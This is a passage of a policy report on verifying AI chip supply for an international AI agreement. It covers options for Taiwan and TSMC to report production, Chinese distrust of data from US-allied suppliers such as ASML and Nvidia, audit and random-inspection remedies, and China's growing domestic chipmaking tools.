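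The United States ended Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, using an informant and leverage that the IAEA lacked. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and defence. The United States could press Taiwan just as hard over false chip data, but it might not want to if the data concealed chips belonging to an American company.

### Trade, chemicals and tuna

Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization, because WTO rules allow any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy to join. Beijing accepted this on condition that China joined first, and Taiwan followed three weeks later, in January 2002. Taiwan can bring trade disputes against other members, and they can bring disputes against it. In 2016 a WTO panel found that Canadian duties on Taiwanese steel pipe broke the rules. If the negotiators of an AI agreement used the WTO's wording, Taiwan could report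 its own chip production without anyone having to call it a state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is open only to states, so Taiwan cannot join it. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. These include thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks that can also be turned into mustard gas. On a strict reading of the treaty, a Taiwanese ink maker cannot buy it from any member, even if Taipei is willing to follow the rules. Inspectors also receive no declarations from Taiwan, which has a large chemical industry. *A ‘Black Hole’ in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (Kassenova, 2011) is named for Taiwan's position outside such treaties.

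Scher and colleagues' draft envisages members withholding chipmaking equipment from non-members. If Taiwan were a non-member, ASML would have to stop supplying TSMC, and much of the world's production of AI chips would eventually stop. The drafters would have to give Taiwan some kind of status, if only to keep the industry running.

Fisheries bodies offer a closer model than trade bodies do, because they check data. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific lets Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity", alongside China. Taiwan reports its catch to the commission, and disputes involving Taiwan can go to binding arbitration.

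In 2005, the equivalent body for Atlantic tuna found that Taiwanese boats were overfishing bigeye tuna and disguising where they had caught it, so it cut Taiwan's quota for the next year by about 70%. Taiwan, which wasn't a member but wanted to keep fishing, then scrapped more than a hundred boats. An inspectorate could hold Taiwan to account in the same way if Taiwan's access to chipmaking equipment depended on honest reports.

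### Taiwan's export records

Taiwanese firms already need a permit to ship sensitive goods to foreign organisations on a government list. In June 2025 the government added 601 names, including Huawei and SMIC, bringing the total to 10,844 (WorldECR, *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list*, 2025). It bases the list mainly on those of friendly countries and of the UN Security Council, on which Taiwan has no seat. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei almost five years earlier, so the change mattered more for other Taiwanese firms.

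The list has gaps. A Taiwanese researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wanted the government to examine organisations that the United States listed before 2022, without copying every American decision. A list also does nothing about a buyer like Sophgo that nobody has listed yet.

Sending AI chips to an unlisted Chinese company was not a crime in Taiwan in mid-2026, even if it broke American law. When Taiwan made its first known arrests of suspected chip smugglers that May, prosecutors had to rely on charges of falsifying documents. The suspects had allegedly sent servers to Japan and then on to Hong Kong, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026). For exports like these, Taiwanese customs may have a declaration listing Japan, but the government would have no licence file identifying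 the servers' intended user.

Taipei plans to change this. In October, economics minister Kung Ming-hsin, who had defended TSMC's confidentiality agreements in 2021, confirmed that AI servers and advanced chips would join the list of controlled goods. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of around $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is about half of what Hao Global paid Lenovo for one circuit board, so deterrence would have to come mainly from the threat of prison.

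Kung gave no starting date. In November the ministry was still planning how to match the American rules, as it had promised in a trade agreement with Washington (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Goods on Taiwan's control list generally need a permit whatever their destination. The change should therefore create government records of AI servers bound for Japan or Malaysia as well as China, which an inspectorate would want.

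Taiwan's government has also used its licensing powers in a dispute over its status. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's de facto embassy, but it reversed the decision two days later. Taiwan might also stop sending data to an inspectorate that called it by a name it could not accept.

### TSMC reports as a company

The inspectorate could sign a contract with TSMC without involving Taiwan's government. Beijing would probably find this the easiest route to accept, because a contract with a company does not imply that Taiwan is a state, and China already deals with TSMC as the owner of a factory in Nanjing.

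Taiwan's government would gain no standing from such a contract and could block it. Its secrecy laws restrict what TSMC may disclose abroad, and a state fund owns about 6% of the company. Inspectors checking TSMC's figures in the factory would also need visas and legal protection, which a company cannot grant. Taiwan gave IAEA inspectors immunities under the 1971 agreement.

The US government might like the speed of a private contract, but it would worry about details of American chip designers' orders reaching the Chinese government. It would probably insist on sealed ledgers or on totals that don't identify customers.

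If TSMC sent false figures, the inspectorate could sue for breach of contract or demand a penalty. The only sanction large enough to deter TSMC would be to cut off its machines and parts, but that would hurt Nvidia, Apple and everyone else who depends on its chips, so the threat would not be very credible. The inspectorate would also need contracts with Taiwan's packaging firms and server assemblers, and none of those firms could supply customs records.

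### Another state reports for Taiwan

The United States could pass on Taiwan's data, much as it shares responsibility for nuclear notifications. Taiwan might accept this because it is used to working through the United States, though Chiang's complaint suggests that the supervision could become humiliating. The United States would see the data first and would have a formal role in Taiwan's most important industry.

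Beijing would very probably refuse for that reason. It inherited the 1971 arrangement, but it would have to approve a new one that made the United States answerable for a territory Beijing claims. It would also have a sound technical objection, because most of TSMC's large AI customers are American, and evidence that one of them had undeclared chips would reach the inspectorate through the US government.

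A neutral country such as Switzerland would not have this conflict of interest, but it would have no power over TSMC and would be vouching for figures it could not check. China could offer to report for Taiwan, but Taipei would reject that outright, and Beijing cannot make TSMC hand over its books.

The main advantage of reporting through the United States is that a member state would be formally responsible for the figures. If they were false, the other members could accuse the United States of a violation, and the United States has the power to make Taiwan correct them. To guard against tampering, TSMC could seal its figures and send the seal directly to the inspectorate before the United States received anything.

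### A technical office signs an agreement

Taiwan could create an office for chip reporting, with a bland name and legal authority at home, and the office could sign an agreement with the inspectorate. AIT and TECRO show that such offices can make detailed commitments about sensitive technology. But both sides wanted their agreement, whereas this one would need the consent of a body that includes China.

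Washington would have little reason to object, since it already deals with Taiwan this way. Taipei would gain the most from this arrangement, because its own officials would talk to inspectors and could explain a discrepancy before anyone else did. Taipei would probably refuse to be called "Taiwan, China", but it has accepted "Chinese Taipei" at the WTO and the Olympics.

Any direct agreement with Taiwan would weaken Beijing's position somewhat, because it would make Taiwan look a little more like a state. Negotiators could offer Beijing a disclaimer like the IAEA's, no vote for Taiwan, and a clause saying that the arrangement sets no precedent. China has accepted similar terms in agreements on tuna fishing. Whether it would accept them for chips depends on how much it wants TSMC's figures, and its position may change with relations across the Taiwan Strait.

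False data would be easier to punish than under a contract with TSMC. The office would answer to the inspectorate and could agree to arbitration. Taiwanese prosecutors, who can search premises and demand bank records, could charge a company that had lied to the office. None of this would help if the government were responsible for the false data, as it was with the nuclear programme. The inspectorate would then need records from someone outside Taiwan.

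### Customers report the same orders

TSMC's customers know what they ordered and what they received. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are American, so the United States could require them to report every wafer and finished chip that TSMC made for them. South Korean memory makers could report the stacks they sent to Taiwan for packaging.

No one would have to settle Taiwan's status, Taiwan's government would not have to sign anything, and TSMC would not have to disclose confidential customer information. The United States could begin under its own laws before any agreement existed. China would have no objection over sovereignty, but nearly all the figures would come from the United States and its allies, and China would have no Taiwanese records to check them against.

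Each customer would report to its own government, which would report to the inspectorate. This works badly when the customer is hiding something. Sophgo would have had to report almost three million chips to Chinese officials, who might have preferred not to pass the number on. The inspectorate would also receive no reports on customers in countries outside the agreement. Only TSMC's records cover every customer, so customer reports are a useful start and a good check on the other three routes, but a poor replacement for them.

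### TSMC's plants abroad

TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, where Taiwan's status does not matter. By October 2025 its plant there was producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States could report the plant's output like that of any American factory. Inspectors could visit with American visas, and a US court could fine TSMC or seize its property if the company lied.

Most of TSMC's advanced chip production will stay in Taiwan for years. The company expects Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once all its planned plants there are finished. Taiwanese officials want overseas plants to use older technology than those at home, so an inspectorate that could visit only the Arizona plants would tend to miss the newest chips.

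Chips made in Arizona may still pass through Taiwan, where TSMC had to send its American wafers for advanced packaging in 2025. Suppose 1,000 wafers leave Phoenix with 44 working processors on each, and 30,000 finished chips come back to the United States. The other 14,000 may be waiting in a packaging plant, or they may have gone straight to server assemblers in Taiwan and on to buyers anywhere in the world. The inspectorate could tell from American records that these chips had not returned, but it would need Taiwanese records to find out where they went. New packaging plants in Arizona would remove this gap for the chips that stay there.

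TSMC's other foreign plants matter less for AI. Its first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older kinds of chip, and the one it is building in Dresden will too. The Nanjing factory also uses older processes, but the usual roles would be reversed there, with Beijing reporting on a Taiwanese company's production and TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan holding the records to check the report.

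## Would China trust data from US-allied suppliers?

Chinese officials could visit TSMC's Nanjing factory themselves. For data on most other advanced chips and machines, Beijing would have to rely on companies based in the United States or in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands, which all depend on the United States for defence.

### What China has objected to

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cites calls by members of Congress for tracking features in exported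 chips, and American experts who had reportedly called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It describes no particular flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control.

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested Chinese ones for sensitive posts. By mid-August the authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This advice also helps Huawei sell chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the concern was about security. The difference would matter to an inspectorate because Chinese engineers could examine a tracking feature and satisfy themselves that it cannot switch off a chip, but no demonstration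 would remove an objection based on market share.

The American memory maker Micron fared worse. In 2023 the same regulator took seven weeks to decide that Micron had failed a cybersecurity review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. If Micron reported counts of its high-bandwidth memory to an inspectorate, China would have to accept figures from a company it has already judged a security risk.

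Chinese commentators also see allied export controls as a tool of American policy. In *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*, Ma (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, who complained that Washington demands that its allies "provide information and regulatory support" and rewrite their rules. A technology analyst quoted by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* thought ASML wanted to expand in China but also had to respond to American demands. Both articles appeared in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, so they show which arguments Beijing is content to see published, not necessarily what its officials believe.

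The case of EUV machines is good evidence for this view. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"; Baazil and Koc, 2025) describes a White House meeting on 18 July 2019 at which the Americans told Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte that the machine SMIC had ordered must not reach China. They threatened to withhold American parts, including a laser that only a firm in San Diego made, and gave him a folder of classified analysis to take home. The Dutch government then blocked the sale at the last minute, as IO+ recounts. It might have reached the same decision alone, but a Chinese official who knew this history would reasonably wonder whether Washington had also prompted the next Dutch decision about ASML.

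American politicians have also obtained data about Chinese customers. In November 2024 the House committee on China asked ASML for its 30 most important Chinese customers and details of all the equipment it had delivered to China, according to IO+'s *European interests in chip industry further pressured by U.S. Congress's demands* (2024). The committee had not legally compelled ASML to answer, though the company had to consider its 8,000 employees in the United States. The Dutch ministry said it was up to ASML what to share.

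The committee's report, published the following October, includes sales figures for the non-American toolmakers up to March and April 2025. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the committee identified SMIC and the memory maker YMTC among the restricted customers. The committee said the toolmakers had cooperated, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. None of this was secret, and it is much better documented than the allegation that caused a scandal a month later.

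### The "eyes and ears" allegation

Baazil and Koc, who had covered ASML for Bloomberg News, published their book in November 2025. Their most damaging claim is about Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until 2024. 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US* summarizes the claim in detail, drawing on a report in NL Times.

In January 2023 the Dutch and American governments agreed to restrict sales of DUV machines to China from that September, with a full ban from January 2024. Until then, under an unwritten "gentleman's agreement", ASML would ship only a limited number of machines that it was contractually obliged to deliver. Baazil and Koc say it sold more. Rutte allegedly warned Wennink that ASML was entering dangerous territory, and told him that Washington wanted it to win back American trust.

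The United States also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China. According to the book, Wennink proposed that ASML keep servicing them and that its engineers report on what was happening inside their Chinese customers' factories. A senior US official told the authors that ASML could be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China.

In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML rejected the story. It called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect" and "significantly misleading", and denied knowingly breaking any agreement. Before publication, ASML had told the authors in writing that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

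Public evidence does not settle who is right. Baazil and Koc interviewed more than a hundred people, nearly all anonymously, and say that their important revelations always have several sources and never come from only one side. In *ASML deserved better* (2025), Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Center, calls the story of the broken gentleman's agreement thinly sourced. She also says Koc once told her privately that the US government had deliberately leaked him information for some of his articles about ASML, but there is only her word for this.

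The two accounts may describe the same conversation. Wennink may have argued in 2023, as his successor Christophe Fouquet did in 2026, that without engineers in China ASML would not know how its machines there were running. An American official may have heard this as an offer to spy. If Washington had accepted such an offer, its officials would have had a strong reason not to discuss it with journalists, so the leak is weak evidence that no such arrangement exists.

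Chinese customers can't tell whether an engineer reports to Washington, because one who does would read the same logs and repair the same parts as one who doesn't. ASML's denial is weak evidence, since the company would presumably deny the story even if it were true. A factory manager in Shanghai who thinks there is a 10% chance that the story is true might still sensibly cut the remote connection. Doing so might mean a few extra hours of downtime when a machine fails, but if an engineer's report put the factory on an American restricted list, the factory could lose its supply of foreign parts.

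If enough managers did this, or hired other firms' engineers, ASML's records of its Chinese machines would get worse. The story could therefore reduce what an inspectorate would learn even if ASML had never told Washington anything.

Baazil and Koc also report that ASML employees told Dutch officials the company could stop EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. China has none of these machines, but its chipmakers could easily suspect that DUV machines can be stopped remotely too, and would then fear sabotage as well as spying.

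A reporting duty for ASML would resemble the allegation, since the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would send everything the inspectorate received to Washington. But China would have agreed to the duty and would know what ASML was reporting. The agreement should probably list the facts that engineers may report, such as a machine's serial number, location and upgrades, and forbid them to report anything else. The inspectorate would lose some useful tips, but ASML's engineers would be more likely to keep their access.

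### What Beijing could learn about the United States

China still has a good reason to want the suppliers' records. Epoch AI attributes about 15.7 million H100-equivalents to companies outside China, the largest of which are American, and only 1.12 million to Chinese companies. The records of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers therefore contain far more information about the American build-up than about the Chinese one.

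The imbalance is even greater for EUV machines. ASML counts 314 working machines, all outside China, and Baazil and Koc put more than a hundred of them in Taiwan. If ASML gave an inspectorate its EUV service logs, it would reveal nothing about Chinese factories but would tell Beijing a great deal about the factories that make American companies' chips.

China would worry that the records left something out. If the US government secretly bought 100,000 H200s and Nvidia omitted them from its report, TSMC and the memory makers would still have records of the parts. Washington would need help in Taiwan and probably South Korea to hide the order.

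TSMC and Samsung don't do everything Washington asks, and in 2021 they refused to tell it who their customers were. But that refusal is less reassuring than it looks, because they could hide a secret American chip order from China by protecting customer confidentiality in the same way.

### Accurate data and fair use

None of the Chinese complaints above is about a supplier miscounting. The internet regulator did not fear that a tracking feature would report the wrong location, and Zhou objected to Washington getting information from its allies at all. In June 2026, by contrast, Washington doubted ASML's account of its own EUV machines.

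China might well believe ASML's list of the DUV machines at SMIC and object to sharing it because its accuracy would make it more useful to American officials. China would be glad for the inspectorate to use Nvidia's list of American customers, but it would need to know that the list was complete.

So China would have to trust that data about American chips is accurate and that data about its own chips will be used fairly. These may need different remedies. For instance, an audit can show that ASML's list is accurate, but not how American officials will use it.

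### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to require the same reports about both powers, but the threshold for investigating missing chips would still favour one of them. Suppose the inspectorate asks questions whenever more than 2% of a country's chips are missing. China could have about 22,000 of its 1.12 million H100-equivalents missing without being questioned. If the 15.7 million all counted as American, the United States could have 314,000 missing, which is nearly enough to reach 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so China would reasonably object to the rule.

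A fixed limit of 20,000 unaccounted-for chips would require American companies to account for their chips to within about 0.13%, while Chinese companies could be wrong by 1.8%. The fixed limit still seems fairer, because what someone can do with hidden chips depends on how many there are, not on how many other chips the country has. It would also raise far more questions for Washington than for Beijing, which might help convince China that the system was not aimed at it.

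Chinese auditors could read the suppliers' raw records themselves, so Beijing would not have to rely on an inspectorate's summary. American auditors would presumably want the same access to Huawei and SMIC, which the Chinese government would have to approve. ASML would be nervous about theft of its secrets. Baazil and Koc describe one Chinese former employee who used the company's secrets to start a company in China, and another who was caught stealing confidential data and then went to work for Huawei. Taiwan might not admit mainland auditors to TSMC at all.

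Chinese auditors might not need to read all of ASML's records if they could choose which ones were checked. ASML would seal its ledger, the auditors would pick entries, and third-party accountants would open and check them. China could then test any part of the ledger it found suspicious, while ASML kept the rest confidential. The accountants would still need to come from somewhere that both sides trusted.

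Inspectors should also check the hardware for a random sample of the chips on a supplier's list. The sample hardly needs to grow with the length of the list. If 1% of the entries were false, checking 300 would very probably turn up at least one of them, whether the list had a million chips or 20 million. This only tests chips that are on the list, so inspectors would also need to pick chips in data centres and look up their serial numbers in the supplier's records, which could reveal sales that the supplier had omitted. Neither check would find a data centre that nobody had declared.

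Both governments would need to know that the choice of which machine to inspect was random. They could each seal a secret number, open both at the same time and add them. Suppose the 314 EUV machines are numbered from 0 to 313, and the United States has chosen 200 and China 250. The total is 450, and dividing by 314 leaves a remainder of 136, so inspectors visit machine 136. Because neither government could control the result, Washington could not steer inspectors away from an embarrassing factory, and Beijing could not use the visits to tour the factories it most wanted to see.

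Chinese suppliers could file matching declarations, with Huawei reporting its AI chips, SMIC its wafers, and Chinese toolmakers their machines. Where a Chinese company had bought from an allied one, each company's declaration could reveal mistakes in the other's. For chips made entirely within China, Washington would have to trust Chinese suppliers much as Beijing would have to trust Nvidia and TSMC.

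China can also learn about American data centres without relying on America's allies. Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company, has been one of the largest suppliers of the optical modules that carry data between AI chips. Large clusters need many of these modules, so Innolight's sales would give Beijing an estimate to compare with Nvidia's figure. The estimate would be imprecise, because the number of modules per chip varies with network design and other companies sell them too, but it might reveal a very large omission.

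Finally, the agreement could say that supplier data may justify a question but never prove a violation. This would keep China from being found in violation on the word of an American ally, and the United States on the word of Innolight. Officials could still use the data unfairly if they chose which discrepancies to pursue, so any discrepancy above the agreed limit should trigger a question automatically.

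The rule would also be useless if a government could dismiss every question without an explanation. An unexplained discrepancy would have to give inspectors the right to visit, and the agreement would have to treat refusing a visit as a violation in itself. China could then lose a case for keeping inspectors out, but not because of ASML's records.

### Could a "swing state" act as broker?

Perhaps a country with ties to both the United States and China could vouch for the data. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that "technological swing states" are well placed for this kind of work. These are middle powers with advanced technology and enough freedom to avoid committing fully to Washington or Beijing.

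Even a developer with full access to a large AI model often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and required disclosures. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs after staged trials without always knowing exactly how they work. Tran argues that when the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, a third country with trusted institutions gains influence because it can do the auditing and certifying.

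Tran uses South Korea, Singapore and India as cases to identify three strategies for such countries. They can delay commitments and hedge, align with a great power on some issues but not others, or mediate between competing sets of rules.

The Netherlands seems to fit well at first. It has ASML, sells to both sides and has used the first two strategies. It blocked EUV sales, phased in its DUV restrictions, and is resisting an American ban on servicing. Ma notes that in November 2026 the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a declaration reaffirming their dialogue on export controls, the day before the Dutch trade minister attacked the MATCH Act in parliament.

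But hedging has not made the Netherlands a trusted mediator. If Baazil and Koc are right about the gentleman's agreement, the Netherlands lost Washington's trust through the delay before the DUV ban, and Beijing still lost access to the machines. The Netherlands also has limited freedom to choose. In 2019 it gave way on EUV after the United States threatened ASML's supply of parts, and in June 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica. Wennink now says that Europe should have protected ASML better from American political interference, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026).

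ASML may soon find it even harder to satisfy both the United States and China. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, as ASML might have to do if the MATCH Act passed.

Taiwan is a harder case for Tran's argument. It has a stronger position in the supply chain than almost any other country, because TSMC makes most of the chips that both powers would want to count. But a certificate is useful only if the other side accepts the authority that issued it. Beijing does not accept Taiwan's government as a legitimate authority, and Taiwan could not hedge very far against the United States, which it needs for its defence.

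Chips and machines are also easier to check than the AI models Tran has in mind. Nobody can tell what a model will do just by inspecting it, so the auditor's reputation matters a great deal. An inspector can, however, go and look at an EUV machine. The Netherlands would therefore mainly contribute ASML's records, which others could check, and Beijing could find them useful without regarding the Dutch government as neutral.

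Another country could do the testing. Singapore, one of Tran's cases, has experienced auditors and good relations with both powers, and it could supply the accountants who open the sealed entries. It is not ideal for tracing chips through Southeast Asia, because its police struggled to establish what happened at Megaspeed and its own companies could be under investigation. It would be better suited to checking ASML's list of machines, in which it has much less at stake.

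## How much will Western suppliers still see as China builds its own tools?

Even if auditors check ASML's list of machines thoroughly, it will cover a shrinking part of Chinese chipmaking as China builds its own equipment. China is much further along in replacing foreign tools for some steps than for others. Chinese factories already buy many of their etching tools from domestic suppliers, but they still print all their advanced chips on ASML machines.

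### Chinese toolmakers

According to China's semiconductor industry association, domestic firms supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the share at over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography. Beijing had set a target of 30%, so the association had some reason to report a high number. The figures also cover only one year's purchases, and domestic firms' share of the machines already in Chinese factories must be lower because they sold so little until recently.

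Naura, a Chinese firm that makes etching and deposition tools, passed KLA in 2025 to become the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales. Since the end of 2025, chip factories adding capacity in China have had to buy at least half their new equipment from Chinese firms, so Applied Materials and Lam will see less of each new factory. But in March 2026, several industry leaders, including the head of Naura, called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

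Most of the 18% in lithography is older types of machine and machines for packaging. Chinese immersion DUV machines, the type that matters for AI chips, are only starting to appear. In July, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, and cited plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of 12 by the end of 2026, but that figure is for Yuliangsheng, a company whose teams Aishengna has absorbed. The two counts may well include the same machines.

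The new machines' design resembles an ASML model from 2008, and SMIC is testing them on simpler chips. ASML has delivered roughly 343 immersion machines to China. If China made 12 of its own in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and all of them worked as well as ASML's, they would make up about 9% of the combined total.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate that China will produce immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology alliance, told Zhang that domestic lithography would gradually become competitive between 2028 and 2030. Low and colleagues wrote a month before the news about Aishengna, but a few machines on trial are still far from commercial scale.

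### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) revealed in December that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen holds an EUV prototype built by former ASML engineers. They reverse-engineered ASML's machines and finished the prototype in early 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, some worked under false names, and the eventual aim is to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines. The prototype, however, contains parts from older ASML machines, as Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) notes. It had generated EUV light but had not made a chip. Beijing wanted chips by 2028, though sources quoted by Asia Times thought 2030 more realistic.

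As of August 2026, there was no report that the prototype had printed a wafer. The light source is one of the hardest parts to build. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, whereas ASML's production machines have about 600. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source is three to five years from mass production.

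Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China publicises EUV prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. According to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV.

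The salvaged parts are the prototype's only link to ASML's records. ASML might be able to trace the parts' serial numbers, but inspectors would first have to get into the laboratory to read them.

### Wafers, memory and finished chips

SMIC makes most of China's advanced chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the forecast conservative, and it excludes the factories that Huawei is building for itself.

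AI chips need very little of this capacity. Huawei's Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 mm² each. By the formula used earlier for TSMC, a wafer holds about 143 of these dies, enough for 36 chips if half the dies work. A million chips would take about 28,000 wafers, or two weeks of SMIC's capacity. An inspectorate that misjudged SMIC's annual output by 3% could be wrong by more than 700,000 AI chips.

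High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 with memory from several sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
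| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |

Chinese suppliers therefore provide the HBM for about a third of the chips that use it. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Chinese suppliers would make enough HBM for 250,000–300,000 chips in 2026. The two estimates agree well, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI took its wafer figures from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis.

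The foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Ascend chips came mostly from a stockpile of more than ten million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. After that, the records of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will contain much less information about new Ascend chips, and they already contain none about the half that use no HBM.

Good figures for packaging are hard to find. Patel and colleagues say Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory. US restrictions keep Huawei from using TSMC, so it presumably packages nearly all its AI chips in China. That would mean about 1.5 million units in 2026, but this figure is just the chip estimate restated, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

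Estimates of China's AI chip production vary widely and need checking. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for Huawei alone. The lowest and highest figures differ by 600,000 chips. If each chip had half the power of an H100, that difference would equal 300,000 H100s, nearly enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

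Huawei's output is still much smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. But under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, even a few hundred of Huawei's chips would matter.

### A data centre of Huawei chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, without supplier records. It uses satellite images to check whether each building was running, from signs such as coloured smears from spinning cooling fans, and estimates each building's power from its cooling equipment. It combines this with company disclosures and assumptions about the chips.

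The Horinger site is thought to use Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. A teardown of a 910C found a TSMC processor and Korean memory, so TSMC and Samsung probably have records of some of Horinger's hardware. Another building, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028, will reportedly use the Ascend 950. By then the chips may contain SMIC processors and CXMT memory, in which case no foreign supplier would have a record of them.

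TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its own data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be about as much computing power as Horinger has now, and half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek wants to use the chips to answer users and has no current plans to train models on them. In December, TechNode reported that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

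Other Chinese companies are training on domestic chips. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan's claim is right, China can already do large training runs without Nvidia chips.

### How foreign suppliers lose sight

Western suppliers lose sight of a Chinese factory's equipment most simply when the factory buys a Chinese machine. No foreign engineer installs it, and no foreign licensing office has a file on it. The Chinese supplier Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Its records presumably list every machine it has delivered, but an inspectorate could get them only with Beijing's consent.

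Western suppliers can also lose track of their old machines in China, even when the machines haven't moved. 虎嗅网 says that without ASML, Chinese factories could keep some of their machines running with their own engineers, stocks of parts and outside service firms. ASML's record of such a machine would end at its last visit.

Foreign parts bought through intermediaries still appear in the supplier's records, but under another customer's name. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly use Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Sources told the *Financial Times* that such lenses might be available on China's second-hand market. If Yuliangsheng got its lenses there, Zeiss's records show a sale to ASML, and ASML's may show a delivery to a factory that later sold the machine.

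Patel and colleagues say companies including CoAsia and Faraday supplied China with non-working chips that had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) attached. A memory maker's records would have listed the HBM stacks as sold to a legitimate customer, and customs papers would have described the goods as chips. In cases like this, supplier records are still useful once somebody has found the part, because its serial number can help trace it back through the sellers.

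### Would a service ban cost more information than it saves in chips?

The MATCH Act would restrict ASML's servicing of machines in China. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. The company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that if a ban forced Chinese factories to learn to maintain the machines themselves, they would keep that ability even if the policy later changed. Lifting the ban might therefore not bring back ASML's engineers or their logs.

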